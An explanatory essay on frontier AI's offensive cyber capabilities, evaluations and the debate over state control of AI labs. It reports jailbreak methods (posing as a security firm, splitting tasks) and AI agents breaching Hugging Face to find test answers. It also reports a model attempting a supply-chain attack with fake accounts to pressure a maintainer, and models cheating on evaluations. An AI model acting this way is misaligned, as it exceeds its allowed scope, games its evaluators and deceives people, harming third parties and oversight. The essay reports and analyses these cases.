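# Frontier AI as a Cyberweapon and Strategic Asset: Who Should Control It?

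## What does it mean to control a frontier AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The label is relative, so a model can lose it within months without changing. The best-known builders are three US companies, Anthropic (whose models are called Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). "General-purpose" means that the same model can summarise a contract, write a program, or search someone else's program for mistakes. Governments became involved because of that last ability. During 2026, both US officials and the companies described the strongest models as matters of national security, and they began to quarrel over who should control them. In that quarrel, "control" refers to several separate powers, which are easier to tell apart with some idea of what a model physically is.

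### How a company makes and runs a model

A model is a network of many simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers set the weights through training, not by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and other material. When the network makes a mistake, a training program adjusts the weights to improve its performance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts guided, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights further by training the model on worked examples, rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The developer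 repeats the training and testing until the model behaves as intended.

Training a frontier AI model produces a set of files containing numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, and copying them costs almost nothing compared with training.

Most users never have access to the weights. The company keeps them on its own servers or on servers rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services. Users reach the model through a chat page or through another firm's software, which sends requests over an application programming interface (API). The company can therefore log what people ask, filter it, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes an open-weight model gives up these controls, because anyone can download the weights and the release can't be undone.

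Customers can copy some of a model's capabilities even if the company keeps its weights perfectly secure. In a technique called distillation, engineers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, without needing the teacher's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, however, because it needs a teacher to copy.

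### One software flaw and the words around it

Suppose a clinic lets patients read their test results online. Each result's web address ends in a number. The software checks that a visitor has logged in, but the programmer forgot to make it check that the result belongs to that visitor. A patient whose result is number 1041 can type 1042 instead and read a stranger's result.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. (The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, also uses the word for weaknesses in an organisation's security procedures.) An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Here it might be a ten-line script that runs through every number and saves each page. A flaw is a zero-day as long as nobody who could fix it knows about it. NIST's glossary similarly defines a *zero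 day attack* as one that uses a previously unknown vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that fixes the flaw, in this case perhaps one line of code. Flaws in an operating system or a web browser are far harder to see, and an attacker may have to combine several of them, but the same terms apply.

A frontier model can read the clinic's code and find the missing check. Both the clinic's programmer and a thief need that information, one to write the patch and the other to write a script that exploits the flaw. This makes the ability dual-use, meaning useful for both defense and offense (or, in other settings, for both civilian and military purposes). Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that hunts for zero-days for defenders, reportedly foiled attempts to exploit a real vulnerability in 2025, but attackers could use the same skill to find vulnerabilities to exploit.

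Developers try to separate the programmer from the thief with safeguards, which include training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A model might agree to repair the clinic's code but refuse to write the script. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. The thief could pose as a security tester hired by the clinic, or split the job into pieces that each look harmless. If the model is open-weight, the thief can instead retrain it until it stops refusing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove, and the spread of risk after release as irreversible.

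### Five decision rights

Control of a frontier AI model can be divided into five decision rights. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written after the disputes of early and mid-2026, identifies four: custody, release authority, access and the final say over what a system may do. The fifth is ownership of the company. People who argue over "nationalising" AI often speak as if a company either has control of its model or has lost it.

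| Decision right | What its holder decides |
|---|---|
| Custody of weights | Where copies of the model exist and who guards them |
| Release | Whether, when and in what form the model leaves the company |
| Access | Which people, firms and governments may use it |
| Permitted uses | What those users may do with it |
| Ownership | Who appoints the company's directors and takes its profits |

Ownership, release, access and custody of a model can belong to different parties. Suppose private investors own a company whose directors decide not to sell their newest model to the public and offer it to forty chosen firms instead. One copy of the weights runs in a cloud provider's data centre, and another runs inside a military network under a contract that forbids certain uses. A government export rule bars foreign nationals from using the model. The investors have ownership, and the directors control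 release. The directors and the export authority both control access, and custody is split between the company, the cloud provider and the military.

The company sets the model's permitted uses in the contract, but if its staff cannot see into the military network, they cannot tell whether the customer is complying. The company then has to rely on the customer's good faith. Whoever sets the rules usually needs some custody of the model, or at least some visibility into its use, to enforce them.

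The example is invented but plausible. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public and gave it to a select group of technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. By early June 2026, there were reports that the National Security Agency was using it to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. Earlier that year, Anthropic and the Pentagon had quarrelled over permitted uses, specifically mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government's temporary restriction in June on Fable 5, a public version of a later Mythos model, concerned release and access. Neither case was about who owned Anthropic. Amazon Web Services reportedly prompted the Fable 5 restriction by telling officials about a possible jailbreak. The Cairo Review therefore suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" alongside the state.

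A company can also use a model internally, on its own research and code, long before releasing it. Outsiders know little about such use, so a state that monitors only releases would learn about a model some time after the company had started to benefit from it.

### The ladder of state involvement

The Cairo Review sets out a staged escalation by which a government could take these rights over.

1. Visibility. Companies must report on their models, computing clusters and accidents, and let officials test what they build. The state sees more but decides nothing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI belongs here: it relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make developers share safety-test results.
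2. Conditional permission. A company may go ahead if it meets conditions, such as serving only vetted users or keeping the weights unpublished. The state now shares in release and access.
3. Operational integration. Companies build classified versions, keep selected models in secure facilities and give government work priority. Custody and permitted uses begin to shift.
4. Ownership, or "hard" nationalisation, which the state would consider only if the earlier stages failed or a crisis struck.

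The ladder is more useful for measuring how much control a state has than for predicting the order in which it will take control. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, puts equity stakes early in the process, alongside subsidies, dependence on government contracts and export controls. President Trump showed interest in public stakes in AI companies in June 2026, and the US government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. The reported use of Mythos by an intelligence agency belongs to the third stage, but the first stage was still largely voluntary at the time.

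Soft nationalisation is the growth of state authority over private AI companies without a change of ownership. The Cairo Review argues that this is already happening in the United States and expects the AI industry to end up somewhat like the defence industry, where firms stay private but depend on the state, employ people with security clearances and put government orders first in an emergency. The term is loose. If a reporting duty is enough to qualify, banks and airlines are softly nationalised too, and the term explains very little. It becomes useful when the speaker specifies which of the five rights has shifted to the state, and how far.

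Light-touch regulation relies on voluntary commitments and disclosure and gives no agency the power to block a model. One example is the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It provides for a classified test of cyber capability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September, company executives and the president signed a "morally binding" commitment at the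 White House. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that this document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

The government can exert more control in practice than its written rules suggest. The disclaimer in the June order applies only to its own section, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. The government restricted Fable 5 in the same month. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly now believe that officials expect early access to new models, even though the order calls it voluntary.

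### The US bodies involved

Four parts of the US government come up repeatedly:

- The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense (or "the Pentagon"), runs the armed forces and buys AI for them.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency inside that department, spies on foreign networks and protects government ones. Under the June order its director decides which models count as covered frontier models.
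- The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, administers legal limits on passing goods, software and technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, even inside the United States.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers.

CAISI has the most hands-on knowledge of the models and the least influence. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards might hide. But the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By November it had no permanent head and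 had stopped publishing its results, and former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). It has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some were still not doing so in December. A newer "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

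### Why a company at all?

Anthropic's caution over Mythos gave advocates of state control their best argument. The Cairo Review argues that a company that withholds a model because it is too good at finding vulnerabilities has "already conceded the central premise behind state control", that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. But the concession shows only that somebody has to hold the model back, which Anthropic did without an order from anyone. It doesn't settle whether a company should be the one to do it.

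Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, thinks AI companies should obviously be nationalized, since nobody would leave a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, worries more about the company that owns the AI than about the AI as a weapon. The top companies are now within a few months of each other, but she argues that a leading one could gain unprecedented power if AI begins to speed up its own development. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* instead warns that licences and central review would protect existing firms and lead to a regulated monopoly. Some of today's leading developers were unknown a few years ago and might never have passed such a review.

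All of them are responding to developers' claims about their own products. If a frontier model can find security flaws in the software that hospitals, banks and armies run on, and can give the country that has it an edge over its rivals, why should a private company decide who keeps the weights, who may use them and for what?

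## How good are frontier models at attacking computer systems?

By the autumn of 2026, the best frontier models could find unknown flaws in widely used software, write working exploits for many of them and take over a small simulated company network, all without human help. There is much less evidence about how they perform against networks that people actively defend, and no public case shows a model causing lasting damage to a country. People who call a model a "cyberweapon" often don't distinguish between these abilities, although the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

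### The stages of an attack

The thief at the clinic needed one flaw and a ten-line script. Getting into a bank or a ministry usually takes longer. The attacker finds a flaw and builds an exploit for it, which gives access to one machine, often an unimportant one. From there the attacker moves through the network, collecting passwords and permissions to reach more important machines, and then tries to keep access by staying unnoticed and leaving a way back in. Someone with a stolen password can skip finding a flaw and building an exploit.

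Models can now handle the first two stages on their own against a good deal of real software, and can also move through small, undefended networks on their own. We have the least public evidence about keeping access, because most published tests have no defenders trying to remove the intruder.

### Finding flaws

The best-known evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 7 April 2026) describes how a small team at the company used it. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and then either wrote a bug report or said it had found nothing. To stop hundreds of copies from finding the same bug,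 the team gave each copy a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

One of these searches found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash OpenBSD machines over the internet. The search's thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure. In FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses, the model found a flaw that human reviewers and automated testing tools had missed for 16 years, though the team thought it would be hard to exploit. Discoveries like these are better evidence than most test scores,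 because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported.

Anthropic extended the search through Project Glasswing, its restricted release of the model. By 22 May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Repairs lagged far behind. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the company's tally for the same day: it had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of them, about 6 per cent. (The two totals do not describe the same set, since the larger one includes the partners' findings.)

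It is hard to say how many of the ten thousand flaws are genuine and as serious as their ratings suggest. Anthropic hired outside contractors to check reports before sending them to maintainers. By April the contractors had reviewed 198 reports and given the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases. They received the most severe reports first, so the result may not hold for the rest. Few of the flaws have been patched, but they could still be genuine, because maintainers need time and Anthropic now describes checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck. Attackers can use any genuine flaw until it is patched, so the list of unpatched flaws is worth stealing.

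Some specialists distrust the figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. He also objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, reviewed Glasswing's public ledger after five months and found many discrepancies. For example, the ledger had received only two bulk updates, so its dates did not show when findings had become public. VulnCheck was disputing Anthropic's accounting, and its analysis still described AI tools as "incredibly valuable" for discovering vulnerabilities.

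Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports and exploits, and promised to release the documents once the disclosure process was over. If a released document matches its fingerprint, that will prove Anthropic already had it in April. Thousands of other findings have no fingerprint, so they can't be checked this way.

Epoch AI, a research group that compiled the public evidence in June, took a middle position. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki (2026), Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's jump in writing exploits was real and large, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that its gain in finding flaws was unclear. Publicly recorded vulnerabilities had risen sharply with Glasswing, but so had spending on finding them, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

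The flaw can also lie in the mathematics a system relies on. HAWK was a proposed method for making digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software update comes from the right sender. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, which cryptographers count in bits. Each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so a fall from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

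HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the attack exposed no one's data. The attack is strong evidence that a model can do original research in cryptography, but it involved no break-in.

### Turning flaws into exploits

Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding flaws than at using them. When the company had it write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits. Firefox's developers had already patched the flaws, and the exploits worked on the engine alone, without a full browser's outer defences. But both models faced the same task, so these limits are unlikely to explain the difference in their results.

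The same team ran several models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause. Level 1 was a basic crash, and level 5 gave the attacker control over what the program did next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. The model also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not build a working exploit for it.

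Anthropic did not train the model specifically for any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and note that the same improvements make the model better at writing patches. If this explanation is right, other developers that improve their models' coding should expect similar gains in attack skill, even if they don't want them.

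OpenAI reported stronger results in September. *Path to Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework and one that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. Hardened systems have added defences that still obstruct an attacker who has found a flaw.

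OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two laboratory tests behind the rating. Company experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel (the core of the system), along with standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a browser exploit that escaped the sandbox, the walled-off area where a browser runs web pages, and executed commands on the computer. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra adapted its exploit to that release in another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control in less than 12 hours.

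In tests by Irregular, a security firm that also evaluated Astra, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Some of Astra's successful attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI has not named the browser or operating system in its own tests, so outsiders can't compare their defences with those of Irregular's targets. The two sets of results may be compatible, but they leave room to doubt whether Astra can defeat "many" hardened systems, as the first definition of Critical requires.

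Standard test scores are not conclusive, because a model can score higher by recalling flaws from its training data. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. In July the most capable models managed to run code of their choice by exploiting an average of 20 of the 41, according to CAISI (2026). Astra scored 100 per cent in September, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws had been in its training data. In one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

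Anthropic is more reserved about its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The model is the company's strongest at cyber tasks, but Anthropic puts it in the lower of two risk tiers, where large operations still depend on human input. The company says it has "yet to see novel offensive capability". To reach the higher tier, a model must run whole operations autonomously, invent new offensive methods and keep its access as defenders respond. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level through exploits alone, so the labels do not show that Astra is a better attacker than Mythos 5.1.

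### Taking over a simulated network

An exploit is only part of an attack, so testers also need to see whether a model can carry out many steps in sequence. CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tests this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the April version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps.

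| Model | Reported in 2026 | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete takeovers in 10 runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 22 | 3 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | May | not given | 3 | AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | not given | 6 | AISI |
| Most capable US models | July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 | CAISI |
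| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China) | July | 17 | 1 | CAISI |

The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the older one, though both had the same name. A regulator that tests a model only once, shortly before release, could miss a change of that size. AISI also limited each run to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A state or a wealthy criminal group could afford to run it for longer.

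Anthropic soon lost its lead. AISI has a separate set of 95 short tasks, in which a model must break into a single system or solve a similar puzzle. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025.

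Open-weight models lag the leading models by months. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In 2025 the usual lag had been six to ten months. Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to release with open weights by the end of July, completed The Last Ones a little over three months after AISI reported the first success by any model. It succeeded in only one of ten attempts, and unlike the leading US models, it never managed to run its own code in ExploitBench. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

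AISI has also tried to measure how fast models are improving. Its testers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of the short tasks, then work out the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. This was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by so much that the test no longer had enough difficult tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI could not tell whether progress had become permanently faster. Anthropic's measurements of its later models suggest a single jump, after which the old pace resumed, though its index measures general ability rather than cyber ability specifically.

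A cyber range differs greatly from a real company's network. In The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to the network, and the designers have built in a route to the end. Nobody is watching for intruders, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

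Irregular's tests suggest that Astra may be less reliable when it has to avoid detection. It succeeded every time in the firm's short challenges on network attack and on finding and exploiting flaws, but 52 per cent of the time in those on evasion. This is one small set of exercises, but the result matters because evasion is what an intruder most needs to keep access.

Cheating makes the results of all these tests harder to interpret. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reads the answer from a badly protected file has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure, but it may have shown a different one, since much of what attackers do is look for things left unprotected.

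### Attacks on live networks

State hackers were using AI well before Mythos. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, which included finding weaknesses, writing exploits and sorting stolen data. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a legitimate security firm and splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Claude also reported finding passwords that did not work and "secrets" that were already public, so somebody had to check its results, which limited how much labour it saved.

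Anthropic reported a similar case in August 2025, in which one criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to write the extortion demands. This work would previously have needed a team. The available accounts of both cases come from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. The company had the records to reconstruct what happened, but it also had an interest in how the attacks were portrayed.

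The clearest case of models breaking into a live network happened by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents turn known flaws into exploits. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The agents reached five customer datasets, a database, internal credentials and some stores of source code. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype.

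Damage does not seem to have been the agents' goal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that reached its users. SANS ISC, a group that monitors internet attacks, treats the operation's speed and autonomy as new but its techniques as familiar in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

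The Hugging Face episode shows more than a test on a range can, because the target was a working company with real customers. It also exposes a problem with developers' ratings. OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical because in testing it could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. The prototype may have done the harder parts at Hugging Face, but a model evidently does not need a Critical rating to take part in a serious intrusion, because many real networks are easier to enter than a hardened target. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

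AISI had its own accident that month when Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack during a routine test. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The model submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to AISI, no harm resulted. Better software defences would not necessarily prevent this kind of accident, because the model reached outside the test by trying to deceive a person.

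### Did Mythos break into classified systems "in hours"?

The most dramatic claim about Mythos came from Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who said in June 2026 that it had broken into almost all classified systems "in hours". Warner has access to secret briefings, so his statement deserves some weight. Taken literally, it describes success against some of the most closely guarded networks in the world, which goes far beyond any published test.

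The significance of the claim depends heavily on what "broken into" means. An agency testing its own defences can give a model source code and an account inside the network, then count it as a break-in if the model finds a way to gain more permissions. Mythos Preview had already taken over an undefended simulated network under similarly favourable conditions, so success within hours in such a test would be unsurprising. A foreign attacker would first have to get into the network, and classified networks generally have no direct connection to the public internet. The attacker would also have to avoid detection by the people monitoring the network.

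We cannot tell from Warner's sentence alone where the model started, what help it had or whether anyone tried to stop it. The sentence could describe a worrying internal audit or something close to a collapse of US government security. The public tests make the audit reading easy to believe, but they provide no evidence of a near-collapse.

### Lasting damage

To do a country lasting damage, an attacker would have to reach important systems, such as those that run power stations, and disable them in a way their owners couldn't quickly repair. Reading a ministry's email does not necessarily weaken the country for long. For a planned conflict, the attacker might also have to stay hidden for months until the right moment.

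The closest public test is AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial controls. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first success by any model. Again, no defenders were present.

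None of the live cases went this far. The Chinese group wanted information, the extortionist wanted money, and the agents at Hugging Face were looking for test answers. The lack of serious damage may reflect the attackers' goals more than their abilities, so it is only weak evidence that models could not cause such damage. But neither a short laboratory run nor a five-day intrusion can show that a model would keep access to a power company's systems for months while engineers patched flaws, changed passwords and rebuilt machines.

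## Could AI decide a cyber conflict or a war?

An attack decides a conflict only if it makes the other side give up what it is fighting for or leaves it unable to keep fighting, so a state could black out a rival's cities and still lose the war. People who expect AI to decide conflicts speak of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals. Winning one war would not meet the stricter definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which requires the leader to get its way "across all levers of power" and stay in that position indefinitely.

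### The argument for a decisive lead

The state with the best AI first gains better hackers, weapons designers and planners. It then uses that AI to build the next one, which widens its lead. Before its rivals can catch up, it disables their armed forces, their networks or their own AI projects, and from then on nobody can challenge it. Any of these steps could fail even if the others succeed. A state might have the best hackers and never get more than six months ahead, or it might pull far ahead in research and still face a rival's nuclear missiles.

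Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument famous in June 2024 with his essay *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagined superintelligence, or AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, providing billions of automated scientists who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage as the US-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it destroyed Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

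The coalition, though, already had its guided bombs and stealth aircraft in service, with crews trained to use them. A state that is ahead in AI would first have to turn its designs into weapons. Aschenbrenner expected robot factories to do this quickly. He also thought that a lead of only months might be enough if the first superintelligences could shut down opposing militaries by hacking, perhaps with help from small drone swarms and new bioweapons. In that scenario, cyber capability matters most because it lets the leader win before rebuilding its armed forces.

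Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of whether AI could decide a war, since a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities does not have to submit. Aschenbrenner believed superintelligence would remove this protection too, with better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage missiles on the ground, and mass-produced interceptors to stop the rest. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also warns that a large lead in AI could let one side attempt a disarming first strike. Edward Geist disagrees, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. He expects AI to make military deception more effective, so that the attacker sees less and deterrence holds.

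An attacker planning such a strike would have to succeed almost completely on the first attempt, against weapons whose positions it could only estimate, because one surviving submarine can destroy many cities. No published test of current models comes close to showing this ability, but the argument concerns future systems, so this doesn't refute it. Aschenbrenner's forecasting record is mixed. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds his dated predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

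Events so far have not supported the claim that a lead in AI helps the leader pull further ahead. Anthropic's lead on the British cyber tests lasted about a month, and Chinese developers were only months behind. An essay in Lawfare argues that this is normal, because weapons technology has always spread to other countries able to build it, and software is easier to copy than a missile. A rival could also catch up at once by stealing the leading model's weights.

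In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Adam Khoja distinguish today's AI-assisted research from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research and development without people. Research could then move so fast that a developer a few months ahead could gain an overwhelming advantage before anyone else reached the same point. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the short leads of 2026 are a poor guide to what happens later. But no one can test their most important premise until someone attempts a recursion, and governments may have to choose a policy before then.

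### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (a founder of the data company Scale AI) use these premises to predict that no great power will let a rival win the race that Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win. In their view, a government that sees a rival nearing superintelligence has a reason to wreck the project first, because the rival might keep control of the system and dominate everyone, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

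Sabotage of a rival's AI project could range from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. If all the great powers know their rivals could do this, none should dare to make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of nuclear strategy. They combine it with efforts to stop dangerous capabilities and advanced chips from spreading, and with investment to stay competitive.

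Hendrycks and Khoja think such sabotage is feasible because frontier AI projects are vulnerable. The data centres are huge and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Most companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. To make the threat of sabotage less dangerous, they want states to agree on a series of escalating responses, starting with mild interference, and to let one another inspect data centres. They also advise states not to fortify their AI projects so heavily that rivals can no longer threaten them.

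Critics doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND research institute, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A cyberattack would be less drastic, but Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. China's leaders might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. The sabotage might also fail, or only delay the project while its owner moved training elsewhere.

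It is also unclear when a state should strike. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and early-warning systems can detect it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an AI project can approach superintelligence in small steps that don't look like attacks, and that some of the work might happen in concealed data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as a red line. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line, since nobody has taken down the US power grid even though it is unclear which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because everyone can see a blackout, while officials would have to infer from intelligence reports that a foreign company had automated its research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses this difficulty.

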